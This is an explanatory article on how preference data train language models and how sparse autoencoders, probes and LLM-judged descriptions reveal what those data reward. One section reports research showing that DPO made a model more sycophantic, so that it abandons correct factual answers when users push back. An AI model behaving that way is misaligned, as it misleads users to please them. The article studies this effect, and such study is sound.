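# Explaining preference data with interpretable features and probes

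## What preference data record and what they leave out

Preference data are comparisons that developers use to train language models. Each entry, called a preference pair, holds a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label rarely comes with a reason. A developer with a few hundred thousand pairs knows which responses were chosen but has to guess what a model will learn from them. Researchers have recently built methods to find consistent differences between chosen and rejected responses, describe each one in words and test it. The fullest accounts are *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) and *Anatomy of Post-Training* by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), which comes from the interpretability company Goodfire.

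Movva and colleagues describe making a preference dataset as drawing a prompt, often from a person, then a set of responses, typically from language models, and finally a label, usually from a person. The source of the label varies by dataset. On LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, users vote. In a Reddit dataset, the labels come from upvotes, and Movva and colleagues keep a pair of comments only if the winner has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Other datasets use an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to compare responses.

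Sometimes nobody compares the responses. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) break down one version of Dolci, the open preference data behind the Olmo 3 models. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected one. The developers reason in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Authorship can also predict the label in human data. In the dataset that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents, experts wrote the chosen answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, so almost any habit that separates expert prose from model prose will also separate chosen from rejected.

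### How a model learns from the label

Preference training comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time. Preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits SFT with the basic ability to follow instructions, and preference training mostly with style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify.

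The older route goes through a reward model, which gives each response a score. The scores connect to the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(c) is the score of the chosen response and R(d) the score of the rejected one, then

P(c beats d) = σ(R(c) − R(d)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so the model learns only score differences from the labels. Training minimises −ln σ(R(c) − R(d)) averaged over all pairs. As Lambert explains, the reward model is normally a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns its last internal vector into a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with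 a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that "maximise reward, minus β times the drift" has an exact solution, which Bhalla and colleagues take as their starting point:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β).

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, π is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. Solving for R gives β · ln(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the score of one response from the score of another response to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly, so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

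A single number per response has to represent everything that made it better. Bhalla and colleagues rewrite this reward as a sum of terms, one per concept (a property described in human words, such as "refuses the request"), assuming that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent. The preference labels constrain the sum but give little information about how to divide it among concepts, and some of the terms may belong to concepts that nobody meant to reward.

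### One label, many reasons

Suppose a user asks for a cheap weekend in Rome. The chosen answer is a bulleted list with bold headings. The rejected answer is prose, and it recommends trains for their lower emissions. Any of the following would fit the label:

- The list was easier to scan.
- The bold headings made the answer look more thorough.
- The reader dislikes environmental advice.
- The reader has nothing against environmental advice but had asked about price.
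- The train takes too long for a weekend, whatever it emits.
- One answer had a more convenient length.
- A stronger model wrote the list, and no reader was involved.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that options differ in many ways, perhaps thousands, and that the Bradley-Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice. People find some causes more plausible than others. In the paper's example, a student picks Brown over Penn State, and we assume that small classes had something to do with it and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not.

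A toy calculation with the Rome pair shows why this matters. Each answer has two features, where a feature is a number meant to track one property of a response. The first is 1 if the answer is a list and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it mentions emissions and 0 if not. The reward is a weighted sum of the two. The table compares three sets of weights on the Rome pair and on a new pair in which both answers are lists but only one mentions emissions.

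| Weight on "is a list" | Weight on "mentions emissions" | Chance that the chosen Rome answer wins | Chance that the emissions answer wins the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | −1 | 88% | 27% |

All three reward models explain the Rome label equally well, but their predictions for the next pair differ. More data helps only to the extent that the use of lists varies independently of whether an answer mentions emissions. If environmental answers are always written as prose, even a million pairs would not resolve the ambiguity.

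Some datasets collect more than the binary label. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) keeps "neutral" as a third verdict, records what evaluators looked at and for how long, and asks them to explain their criteria afterwards. Such explanations are useful evidence, but people do not describe their own choices very reliably. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants whose decisions depended on very few features still reported relatively more features as relevant. Half of Dolci has no annotators to ask, because its labels follow from which model wrote the text.

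### Why a list of suspects falls short

The earliest work on the contents of preference data picked an attribute that researchers suspected mattered and measured whether preferences favoured it. Movva and colleagues trace this history through Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy (2023), Singhal and colleagues on length (2024) and Zhang and colleagues on format bias, in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). This method works well when researchers guess the right attribute. In the Rome pair, it would probably catch the list and the length but miss the emissions, because few people would think to test whether annotators penalise environmental advice.

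Chosen and rejected responses can also differ very little on the usual features, such as length and refusal rate. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940, and the refusal rate is around 72–73% for both. These averages don't show that refusals were irrelevant, because refusals could be chosen more often on dangerous requests and rejected more often on harmless ones, and the two effects would cancel. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop forerunner of the Movva paper, finds that across six datasets, five to ten concepts account for much of what text embeddings can predict about the labels. The list of relevant concepts may therefore be short, but the difficulty is finding it without specifying the concepts in advance.

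### Texts as vectors

To search for differences nobody has named, one first has to convert the responses to numbers. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and gives texts with similar content similar vectors. The one that Movva and colleagues use produces 1,536 numbers. A language model also computes internal vectors, called activations, as it processes a text. With either kind, one can subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's to record how the two differ, but the individual numbers in the result have no evident meaning.

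A direction gives each number in such a vector a weight. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives one score. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average vector of one group of texts from the average vector of another, which gives the difference-of-means direction. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares chosen and rejected responses and finds that their activations mostly overlap, though the means of the two groups are clearly apart. Shuffling the labels brings the means together, so the gap does reflect the labels.

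A direction between chosen and rejected responses mixes everything that distinguishes the two groups. In the Rome case, these differences are layout, topic and perhaps author. To isolate one concept, the groups have to differ in that concept and as little else as possible. Bhalla and colleagues do this by having GPT-4.1-mini answer the same prompts both neutrally and with a given trait, such as formality.

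A linear probe produces the same kind of score, but training sets its weights to best separate examples that have the property from examples that don't. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar method. They have a language model judge which of two options ranks higher on a named dimension, such as privacy in moral dilemmas. They then convert these judgments into scores and fit a direction in the embedding space that reproduces the scores.

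Both techniques start from a concept someone already has in mind, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the vectors alone. An SAE is a small network that learns a list of features and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. The difference vector for the Rome pair might become a large positive value of feature 12 and a negative value of feature 27. The features have no names, so someone would have to look at other pairs with large values of feature 12 to discover that it tracks bulleted lists. Some features may not match a concept people would recognise.

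### What the pairs can measure and what the labels express

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a way in which the two responses in a dataset's pairs consistently differ, regardless of which response was chosen. An expressed preference is a measurable one that also predicts which response was chosen. If both responses in every pair were bulleted lists, we couldn't learn from the data whether people like lists, however many people labelled the pairs.

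The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its responses were generated. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues find that they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. These answers differ in content, such as whether they offer concrete tips or advice about mindset, or whether they are optimistic or critical. Researchers can identify these differences before collecting any preference labels.

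### Three claims about one concept

A concept hypothesis is a testable claim that a named concept separates chosen from rejected responses, everywhere or in some stated context. Take "mentions environmental impact". It is easy to slide between three claims about it:

1. It predicts the label. Across the dataset, responses that mention environmental impact lose more often than comparable responses that don't.
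2. It caused the choice. Had the prose answer left out the emissions and stayed otherwise the same, the reader would have been more likely to pick it.
3. A model will pick it up. After training on the pairs, the model mentions environmental impact less, perhaps even to users who ask about it.

A regression on the labels can support the first. The second calls for edited responses, and the third for a training run.

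A feature can predict people's choices without causing them in the way one would assume. The Rome pair imitates a real pattern in Community Alignment, where answers that mention sustainability tend to lose. In one pair, a beginner wants help building a website, and the rejected answer opens with the environmental impact of having one. Movva and colleagues read such examples and conclude that the topic was probably just irrelevant to the prompts. If so, irrelevance is the confound, a property that occurs with the topic and may be the real reason for the label. They also point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause anyone's choice. A model that learned to avoid sustainability from these pairs could also avoid it on prompts where it matters.

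A model also won't necessarily learn a concept that predicts preferences. In the closed-form solution above, training multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with its reward, so a response with almost no probability needs an enormous reward to become common. Bhalla and colleagues therefore consider it nearly impossible for preference training to teach a concept that is too rare after SFT without damaging the model more broadly. They test the third claim by comparing the changes they predict from the data with those they observe after DPO. The two agree well overall, but less well for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt.

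Reading preference pairs is least helpful when a model picks up a concept that the pairs don't seem to contain. Blank and colleagues measure how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. In Olmo 3's 7B model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO on Dolci. Only 4% of the Dolci pairs have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, none of which showed the model giving in wrongly. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of chosen and 6.41% of rejected responses. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Based on these counts, one would have expected DPO to make the model slightly less sycophantic.

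They favour an explanation based on which models wrote the responses. On the same test, Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on pairs written by these two models gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76). The trained models all had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only multiple-choice questions followed by pushback. Still, the effect of reversing the labels is hard to explain unless the pairs carried a signal that was too weak in any single pair for a reader or a judge to see.

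## Turning a pair of responses into a few features

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, presents a method called WIMHF. The method's first stage turns each preference pair into 32 numbers, most of them zero, without using information about which response won.

### Subtracting one response from the other

The two responses first go into random order as A and B, so that being "A" carries no hint about the label. Movva and colleagues embed each response separately with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model and subtract the results:

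e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

Each embedding has 1,536 numbers, and so does the difference, e_Δ. Subtracting mostly cancels what the two responses have in common. Both Rome answers are about a weekend in Rome, so little of that topic remains in e_Δ, but their differences in layout and in what they say about emissions do remain. The subtraction also loses information, since e_Δ would look much the same whether both answers mentioned emissions equally or neither did. This loss doesn't matter under the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two scores. It seems to matter little in practice too, since Movva and colleagues predicted labels better from the difference than from the two embeddings side by side.

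The method comes from work on single texts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, from the same OpenAI model. *Position* (2025) describes a later pipeline, also led by Movva. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that predict some outcome (such as how many readers engage with a headline) and has a language model describe them. This produced better hypotheses than selecting raw embedding numbers without an SAE. WIMHF applies the same idea to differences between texts.

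Movva and colleagues drop prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may dominate those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. They keep tied pairs at this stage because these still show how two responses differ.

### Training the autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from them. Adapted to differences, the equations that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give are

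z = BatchTopK(W_enc e_Δ + b_enc),

ê_Δ = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc has 32 rows of 1,536 weights. Each row is a direction and gives one raw value per pair. The decoder holds a vector of 1,536 numbers for each feature, multiplies it by the feature's value and adds up the results. The two b terms are constants that training also adjusts. In total, training adjusts just under 100,000 numbers to bring ê_Δ close to e_Δ.

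BatchTopK limits how many features are active across a batch of pairs. Without such a limit, every pair would use all 32 features, and there would be no particular reason to expect each feature to match one recognisable property. For a batch of B pairs, the encoder produces 32 × B raw values. BatchTopK keeps the 4 × B largest and sets the rest to zero, so pairs have four active features on average. An older rule, TopK, keeps exactly the same number for every input. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on a language model's activations, it used one feature for some inputs and more than 80 for others. That flexibility suits preference pairs because two refusals may differ in one respect, while a joke and an essay may differ in eight.

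During training, a pair's features depend partly on the other pairs in its batch. A fixed threshold removes this dependence after training. To compute the threshold, Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest surviving positive value in each of many batches and average these minima. They then set any value below the threshold to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same procedure.

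WIMHF also asks more of the first eight features than of the rest. Let d_j be the decoder's vector for feature j, and let L_q be the squared error when the decoder uses only the first q features:

L_q = ‖e_Δ − (z_1 d_1 + … + z_q d_q + b_dec)‖².

Training minimises L_8 + L_32, averaged over pairs. This is a two-level version of the Matryoshka SAE from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The first eight features must give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, so they tend to pick up broad differences, and the other 24 can add detail. In an ordinary SAE, a specific feature can replace a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a feature for formatted text might stop activating on bulleted lists once a separate list feature exists. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) calls this problem feature absorption and credits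 the nested design with reducing it.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a second training run may find different features, even with nesting. Movva and colleagues checked this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. They trained two SAEs from different random starting points and matched each feature to the one in the other SAE with the most similar description. Most features had a close counterpart, but some of the published matches are loose. One pairs a feature for questioning the user's motives with a feature for asking questions or expressing confusion instead of addressing the request.

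### Why the features have signs

Most SAEs pass their raw values through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes sense for a single text, where a feature such as Hebrew script is either absent or present to some degree. But Movva and colleagues are representing the difference between two texts, so they want a positive value to mean "more of this in A", a negative value to mean "more of this in B", and zero to mean no difference. ReLU would turn the negative values into zero, making "more of this in B" indistinguishable from no difference.

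The SAE still has to reconstruct the pairs in which B has more of the concept, so it uses a second feature that points the opposite way. Movva and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs learned these redundant pairs of features, one for a concept in A and one for the same concept in B. Because the order of the responses is random, each concept should be stronger in A about as often as in B, so nearly every feature would need an opposite. Thirty-two features would then cover only about 16 concepts. WIMHF therefore drops ReLU so that a feature's value can be positive or negative.

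Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) make this argument for SAEs in general in *AbsTopK*. If a concept lies along a direction d, a signed feature can represent both +d and −d, but an SAE restricted to non-negative values needs a separate feature for each. Their rule keeps the k values furthest from zero. Movva and colleagues write only that WIMHF keeps the "largest" values. This must also mean furthest from zero if negative values are to be useful, because a rule that ranked −1.7 below +0.1 would discard almost all of them.

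The benefit of signed features is less clear on ordinary activations. Zhu and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than TopK in most settings, across four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found errors 30–40% lower than TopK's on synthetic data but higher on real activations from a language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. This disagreement matters little for WIMHF, because randomly ordering the two responses guarantees that differences in a concept occur in both directions.

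### The Rome pair as features

A is the bulleted answer about Rome, and B is the prose answer that recommends trains. The values below are invented, and the threshold is 0.8.

| Feature | What it tracks | Raw value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Formatted text instead of plain prose | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 12 | Bulleted lists | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| 19 | Attention to price | +0.3 | 0 |
| 27 | Environmental impact | −1.7 | −1.7 |
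| 30 | Travel by train | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The other 27 features have small raw values and are also set to zero, so four numbers now describe the pair. Only feature 2 of these four is among the first eight features. With just those eight, the decoder can reproduce the difference in layout but not the difference in topic, and the missing part adds to the error in L_8. For L_32, the decoder uses all four features.

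Swapping the two answers would flip the signs, exactly if the encoder's constants are zero and roughly if they are small. With ReLU, features 27 and 30 would both be zero for this pair, as they would for two answers about Python code, and the encoder would need two more features to represent that B mentions emissions and trains.

Several possible reasons for the reader's choice are now measured by numbers, including the emissions, which no researcher thought to look for. The SAE still does not capture other reasons. It has no feature for "a stronger model wrote this" unless authorship leaves a consistent trace in the embeddings. It also can't represent that the emissions were irrelevant, because that depends on the prompt, and the SAE isn't given the prompt.

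### How many features a dataset needs

SAEs for language models usually have far more features. Bussmann and colleagues used between 3,072 and 24,576. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for the kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, used 3,000, with an average of 50 active. An SAE trained on a language model's activations has to cover anything a text might be about. In a preference pair, the subject mostly cancels out, and Movva and colleagues find that a small number of fairly specific differences remain.

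They tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on seven datasets. They counted how many features were distinct from one another and had a description that held up when a separate annotator applied it. The share of such features fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128. Another table in the paper gives 18 out of 32, or 56%, for the default setting, so the downward trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

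AUC measures how well the features predict the labels. It is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Using more than 32 features did not raise the AUC. The reduction to about four active features loses some predictive information. On average, the SAE keeps 84% of the improvement over guessing that a linear classifier achieves with all 1,536 numbers. The loss is greatest on HH-RLHF, where the AUC falls from 0.647 to 0.587 and the SAE keeps about three fifths of the improvement.

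Although 32 features are enough for prediction, they may miss some concepts worth knowing about. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 32 features gave 24 distinct, well-described ones, and an SAE with 128 gave 72. A developer looking for a rare but harmful preference might reasonably choose the larger SAE and accept the duplicates. Movva and colleagues suggest more features for datasets with varied prompts and responses, and more active features per pair for long responses, which can differ in more ways.

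### Leaving out the prompt

In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, knowing the prompt added little to predictions of the preference labels. Embeddings of the responses alone gave an average AUC of 0.717. Adding the prompt raised it to 0.722, and adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised it to 0.726.

Movva and colleagues suspect that responses often reveal the relevant parts of the prompt. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows that the user cared about price. Another, simpler reason a linear classifier gains nothing from a separate prompt vector is that both responses answer the same prompt and their order is random, so the prompt alone cannot indicate whether A or B won. The prompt helps only when it changes how much some difference between the responses matters.

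Interaction terms let the weight on a feature depend on the prompt. Suppose that mentioning emissions counts against an answer about cheap travel but in favour of an answer about climate policy. A classifier without interactions has to use one weight for both, so the two effects partly cancel. A term that multiplies "the prompt is about the environment" by "A mentions emissions more than B" allows a different weight for environmental prompts. On HH-RLHF, interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, much more than the average gain. This is consistent with the dataset's mix of harmful and harmless requests, since the value of a refusal depends on what the user asked. The small average gain therefore isn't good evidence that the prompt rarely matters.

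### Text embeddings or a model's activations

Computing a text embedding requires no access to the model that a developer plans to train. The choice of embedding model seems to matter little. Movva and colleagues got similar feature descriptions when they repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with an open model, ModernBERT.

How much an embedding leaves out depends on the dataset. For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. On LMArena, a linear classifier on the response embeddings does almost as well as the reward model, with an AUC of 0.712 against 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the classifier reaches only 0.647, against 0.789 for the reward model. The reward model may do better there partly because it detects whether a response is correct for its prompt, which is hard to tell from the response alone.

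Activations take more work because a language model produces a vector for each token at each layer, so a researcher has to choose a layer and combine the token vectors, for example by averaging. But activations can preserve small details of the text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to compare the responses of different chat models, and lists differences such as backticks around technical terms, punctuation at the end of sentences and garbled special characters. Researchers can also use activations to track a feature inside a model before and after preference training, which they can't do with an outside embedding model.

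SAEs for activations usually learn their features from a large general corpus. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that this means searching for possible hypotheses in that corpus before looking at the dataset under study. One advantage is that a feature keeps its meaning across datasets. WIMHF, by contrast, trains a new SAE for each dataset, so feature 12 on Reddit is unrelated to feature 12 on LMArena. The disadvantage of a general SAE is that thousands of its features are irrelevant to the pairs being studied, and it may lack one for a difference specific to them.

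Some concepts also don't fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along curves. SAEs tend to split each such concept across several features that cover overlapping parts of its range. Someone who looks at only one of these features may find no clear meaning in it, or the wrong one. On synthetic data with known curves, the SAEs did best with about four active features per input; with more, redundant features became active together. Difference embeddings may have similar trouble with graded properties, because the step from a curt answer to a neutral one may not point in the same direction as the step from neutral to florid.

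### One direction fitted to the labels

A researcher who only wants to predict the label can skip the SAE and fit a linear probe to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) did this with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin averaged the model's activations after each loop over the last 384 tokens of a conversation, which gave 2,048 numbers per loop. Kirin used 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for training and 8,000 for evaluation.

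Kirin compared two probes. The pairwise probe learns a direction w from the differences between chosen and rejected replies. The single-response probe looks at one reply at a time and learns to label it as chosen or rejected. The first appears to compare replies and the second to judge each on its merits, but

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B,

where h_A and h_B are the averaged activations for the two replies. The pairwise probe therefore gives each reply a score and subtracts, much like a Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear reward. The single-response probe scores a reply as w · h plus a constant, and the constant cancels when its two scores rank a pair. Both probes rank pairs with the same family of functions. They may settle on different weights, because one learns from 32,000 differences and the other from 64,000 labelled replies, and because the pairwise probe has a penalty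 on large weights that is twice as strong.

| Method | Correct pairs, last loop | Correct pairs, all four loops |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise probe | 61.5% | 60.6% |
| Single-response probe, ranking the pair | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| Pick the longer reply | 51.8% | – |

On the last loop, the 0.7-point gap between the probes is within the margin of error (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7). With all four loops, the gap is 1.3 points (0.3 to 2.3). The single-response probe labels only 54.9% of replies correctly when it scores them one at a time. Scoring single replies is harder because one standard has to work for all prompts, whereas comparing a pair cancels most of the effect of the shared conversation.

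A linear probe scores each reply separately, so it can't reveal whether a reply's appeal depends on which reply it is compared with, as the strength of a move does in rock-paper-scissors. Kirin tested this with two small neural networks. The one that scores each reply separately ranked 64.9% of pairs correctly, and the one that reads both together ranked 65.6%. The difference of 0.7 points (0.0 to 1.4) counts as unresolved under a rule that Kirin fixed before fitting the networks. In two further comparisons, one with all four loops and one with another version of Ouro, reading both replies together gave no advantage.

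WIMHF's features lie in between. Without the threshold, a weighted sum of them would be a linear probe restricted to 32 directions. With the threshold, the identity above no longer holds. Suppose A is 0.6 more formal than B, B is 0.6 more formal than C, and the threshold is 0.8. The formality feature is then zero for A against B and for B against C, but 1.2 for A against C.

The larger difference is in what a researcher learns. The probe would give the Rome pair a single score, while the SAE would represent the list and the emissions as separate features. However, the SAE is trained without the labels and usually predicts them less well.

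### How 95% became 65%

The first version of Kirin's study reported much higher numbers. A small neural network that compared two replies picked the preferred one 95.2% of the time. The pairwise probe scored 84.5%, and the single-response probe labelled 21.75% of replies correctly. Kirin concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies. In the third version, Kirin withdraws this evidence and traces the numbers to errors that could occur in any study of preference pairs.

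The comparison network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Rerunning that test gives 94.9% accuracy, but putting the preferred reply second gives 19.2%. When the scores for each pair are averaged over both orders, the network is right for 64.7% of pairs. An earlier check missed this because it established only that the scores moved in opposite directions when the replies were swapped, which they did even though every score included a constant bonus for the first reply.

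The probes' training and test data contained some of the same pairs. Kirin had entered each pair in the pairwise probe's data twice, once as a difference and once with all signs reversed, and then split the rows at random. A probe that fits a difference also gets its sign-reversed copy right, so the test partly measured memorization. For the single-response probe, 74% of test replies had their partner in the training data. The partner came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which explains why it did worse than guessing. Assigning whole pairs to either training or testing fixes this.

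Version 2 fixed both problems but reported too low an accuracy for the pairwise probe, 56.5%. Its software cut off the ends of long conversations, and the two members of an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply. This made the inputs identical for 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe scored all 649 pairs exactly zero, and the evaluation counted each zero as a mistake. Counting these ties as half right raises the accuracy to 60.6%, which the probe also reaches when the software keeps the end of the conversation.

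## Putting a feature into words and checking the words

WIMHF's first stage produces a column of numbers for each feature. Feature 27 is −1.7 for the Rome pair and zero for most other pairs, but a reader can't tell from the numbers alone that it concerns the environment. In the second stage, one language model writes a description of each feature and another tests the description.

The approach comes from work on neurons, the individual units of a neural network. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They gave a language model a neuron's activity on a set of texts, and it wrote an explanation of what activated the neuron. A model then predicted the activity from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched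 the actual activity. These simulations took a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced them with classification questions, such as which of several texts contain something that activates the feature. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated several explanations from different sets of examples and picked among them. WIMHF combines these ideas, using several candidate descriptions, a simple question for the judge and a correlation as the score.

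### Writing the description

To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the top 5% of its values and show them to GPT-5. They ask it to identify the most apparent difference between A and B in each pair, and then to name one property that fits all five. The description has to be short and concrete, so "is helpful" would be too vague. They repeat this with different draws to get five candidate descriptions, and later keep the one that scores best.

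Drawing five examples several times helps because any one set of five can share a property by coincidence. An irrelevant property that sets A apart in half of all pairs will do so in all five examples about 3% of the time. Long responses may have dozens of such properties, so a single draw would sometimes mislead GPT-5.

Each description applies to response A when the feature's value is positive. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing a feature's encoder and decoder weights together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many descriptions therefore refer to something missing from the response. One feature on Community Alignment is described as "doesn't discuss food or cooking", which is true of almost any answer on its own. The description doesn't make clear that the feature is meant to be active only when the two responses differ in this respect.

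The prompt may also make features look tidier than they are. It states that the responses in every pair differ along a single axis and requires exactly one description, so even a feature that tracks a mix of properties gets a neat phrase. One of the prompt's sample descriptions, "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing", reappears word for word in the results for PKU-SafeRLHF. Because that is a safety dataset, the phrase may well be accurate, but GPT-5 might have drawn a finer distinction without the example.

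### How fidelity works

Fidelity measures how well a description reproduces the feature's values. For each candidate description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 pairs that GPT-5 did not see and decides which response the description fits better. It answers +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. Then

fidelity = corr(z_i, a_i),

where z_i is the feature's signed value for pair i, a_i is the judge's answer, and corr is the Pearson correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For the Rome pair and the description "mentions environmental impact", the judge should answer −1, in agreement with the value of −1.7. With 32 features and five candidates each, one dataset takes 48,000 of these judgments.

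Movva and colleagues keep a feature if the correlation of its best description differs significantly from zero. Because each of the 32 features tested could produce a false positive, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each feature must therefore reach p < 0.0016.

This sounds strict, but 300 pairs are enough to detect very weak relationships. The test statistic for a correlation r is

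t = r · √298 / √(1 − r²).

It has to exceed about 3.19, which requires r above about 0.18. A description can therefore pass while accounting for about 3% of the variance in the feature's values (r² ≈ 0.033).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the feature is always +1 or −1, equally often, and that the judge always picks a side. If the judge picks the right response in a fraction q of pairs, the correlation is 2q − 1. A fidelity of 0.18 then means that the judge picks the right response in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

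### The fidelity values

In their October 2025 preprint, Movva and colleagues reported that most features pass the test, but gave no average fidelity. The conference version compares the SAE with two simpler ways to get 32 features from the same embedding differences. One takes the 32 embedding numbers that vary most. The other uses principal components, which are the directions along which the differences vary most. Features from all three methods go through the same description and scoring procedure, and the results are averages over seven datasets.

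| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features that pass | Features that pass and are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

A fidelity of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variance or, in the simplified case, to the judge picking the right response in two thirds of pairs. However, the mean fidelities must include features that failed the test, since the mean for principal components is below the threshold of 0.18. If the failed SAE features have fidelities between 0 and 0.18, those that passed average between 0.43 and 0.54, and the judge would be right in 71–77% of pairs in the simplified case. A typical retained description is therefore much better than the threshold requires. The published feature lists don't give individual fidelities, so readers can't tell a description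 that scored 0.2 from one that scored 0.7.

The comparison also shows that passing the test establishes little, because about 40% of the individual embedding numbers get a description that passes, even though nobody designed them to match human concepts. The SAE does clearly better, but the comparison may favour it because Movva and colleagues score each feature only on pairs where its value isn't zero. The SAE's threshold sets small values to zero, while raw embedding numbers and principal components are almost never exactly zero. Unless Movva and colleagues also applied a threshold to these, the test pairs for them include many with differences too small for a judge to notice.

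Leaving out the zeros also means that fidelity tests whether a description identifies the right response when the feature is active, but not whether it identifies when the feature is active. Suppose feature 27 responds only to answers that open with an environmental warning. The description "mentions environmental impact" could score well on those pairs, even though it also fits many pairs where the feature is zero. A finding about the feature would then not hold for environmental content in general. One could check for this by adding some pairs with a value of zero and seeing how often the judge answers 0.

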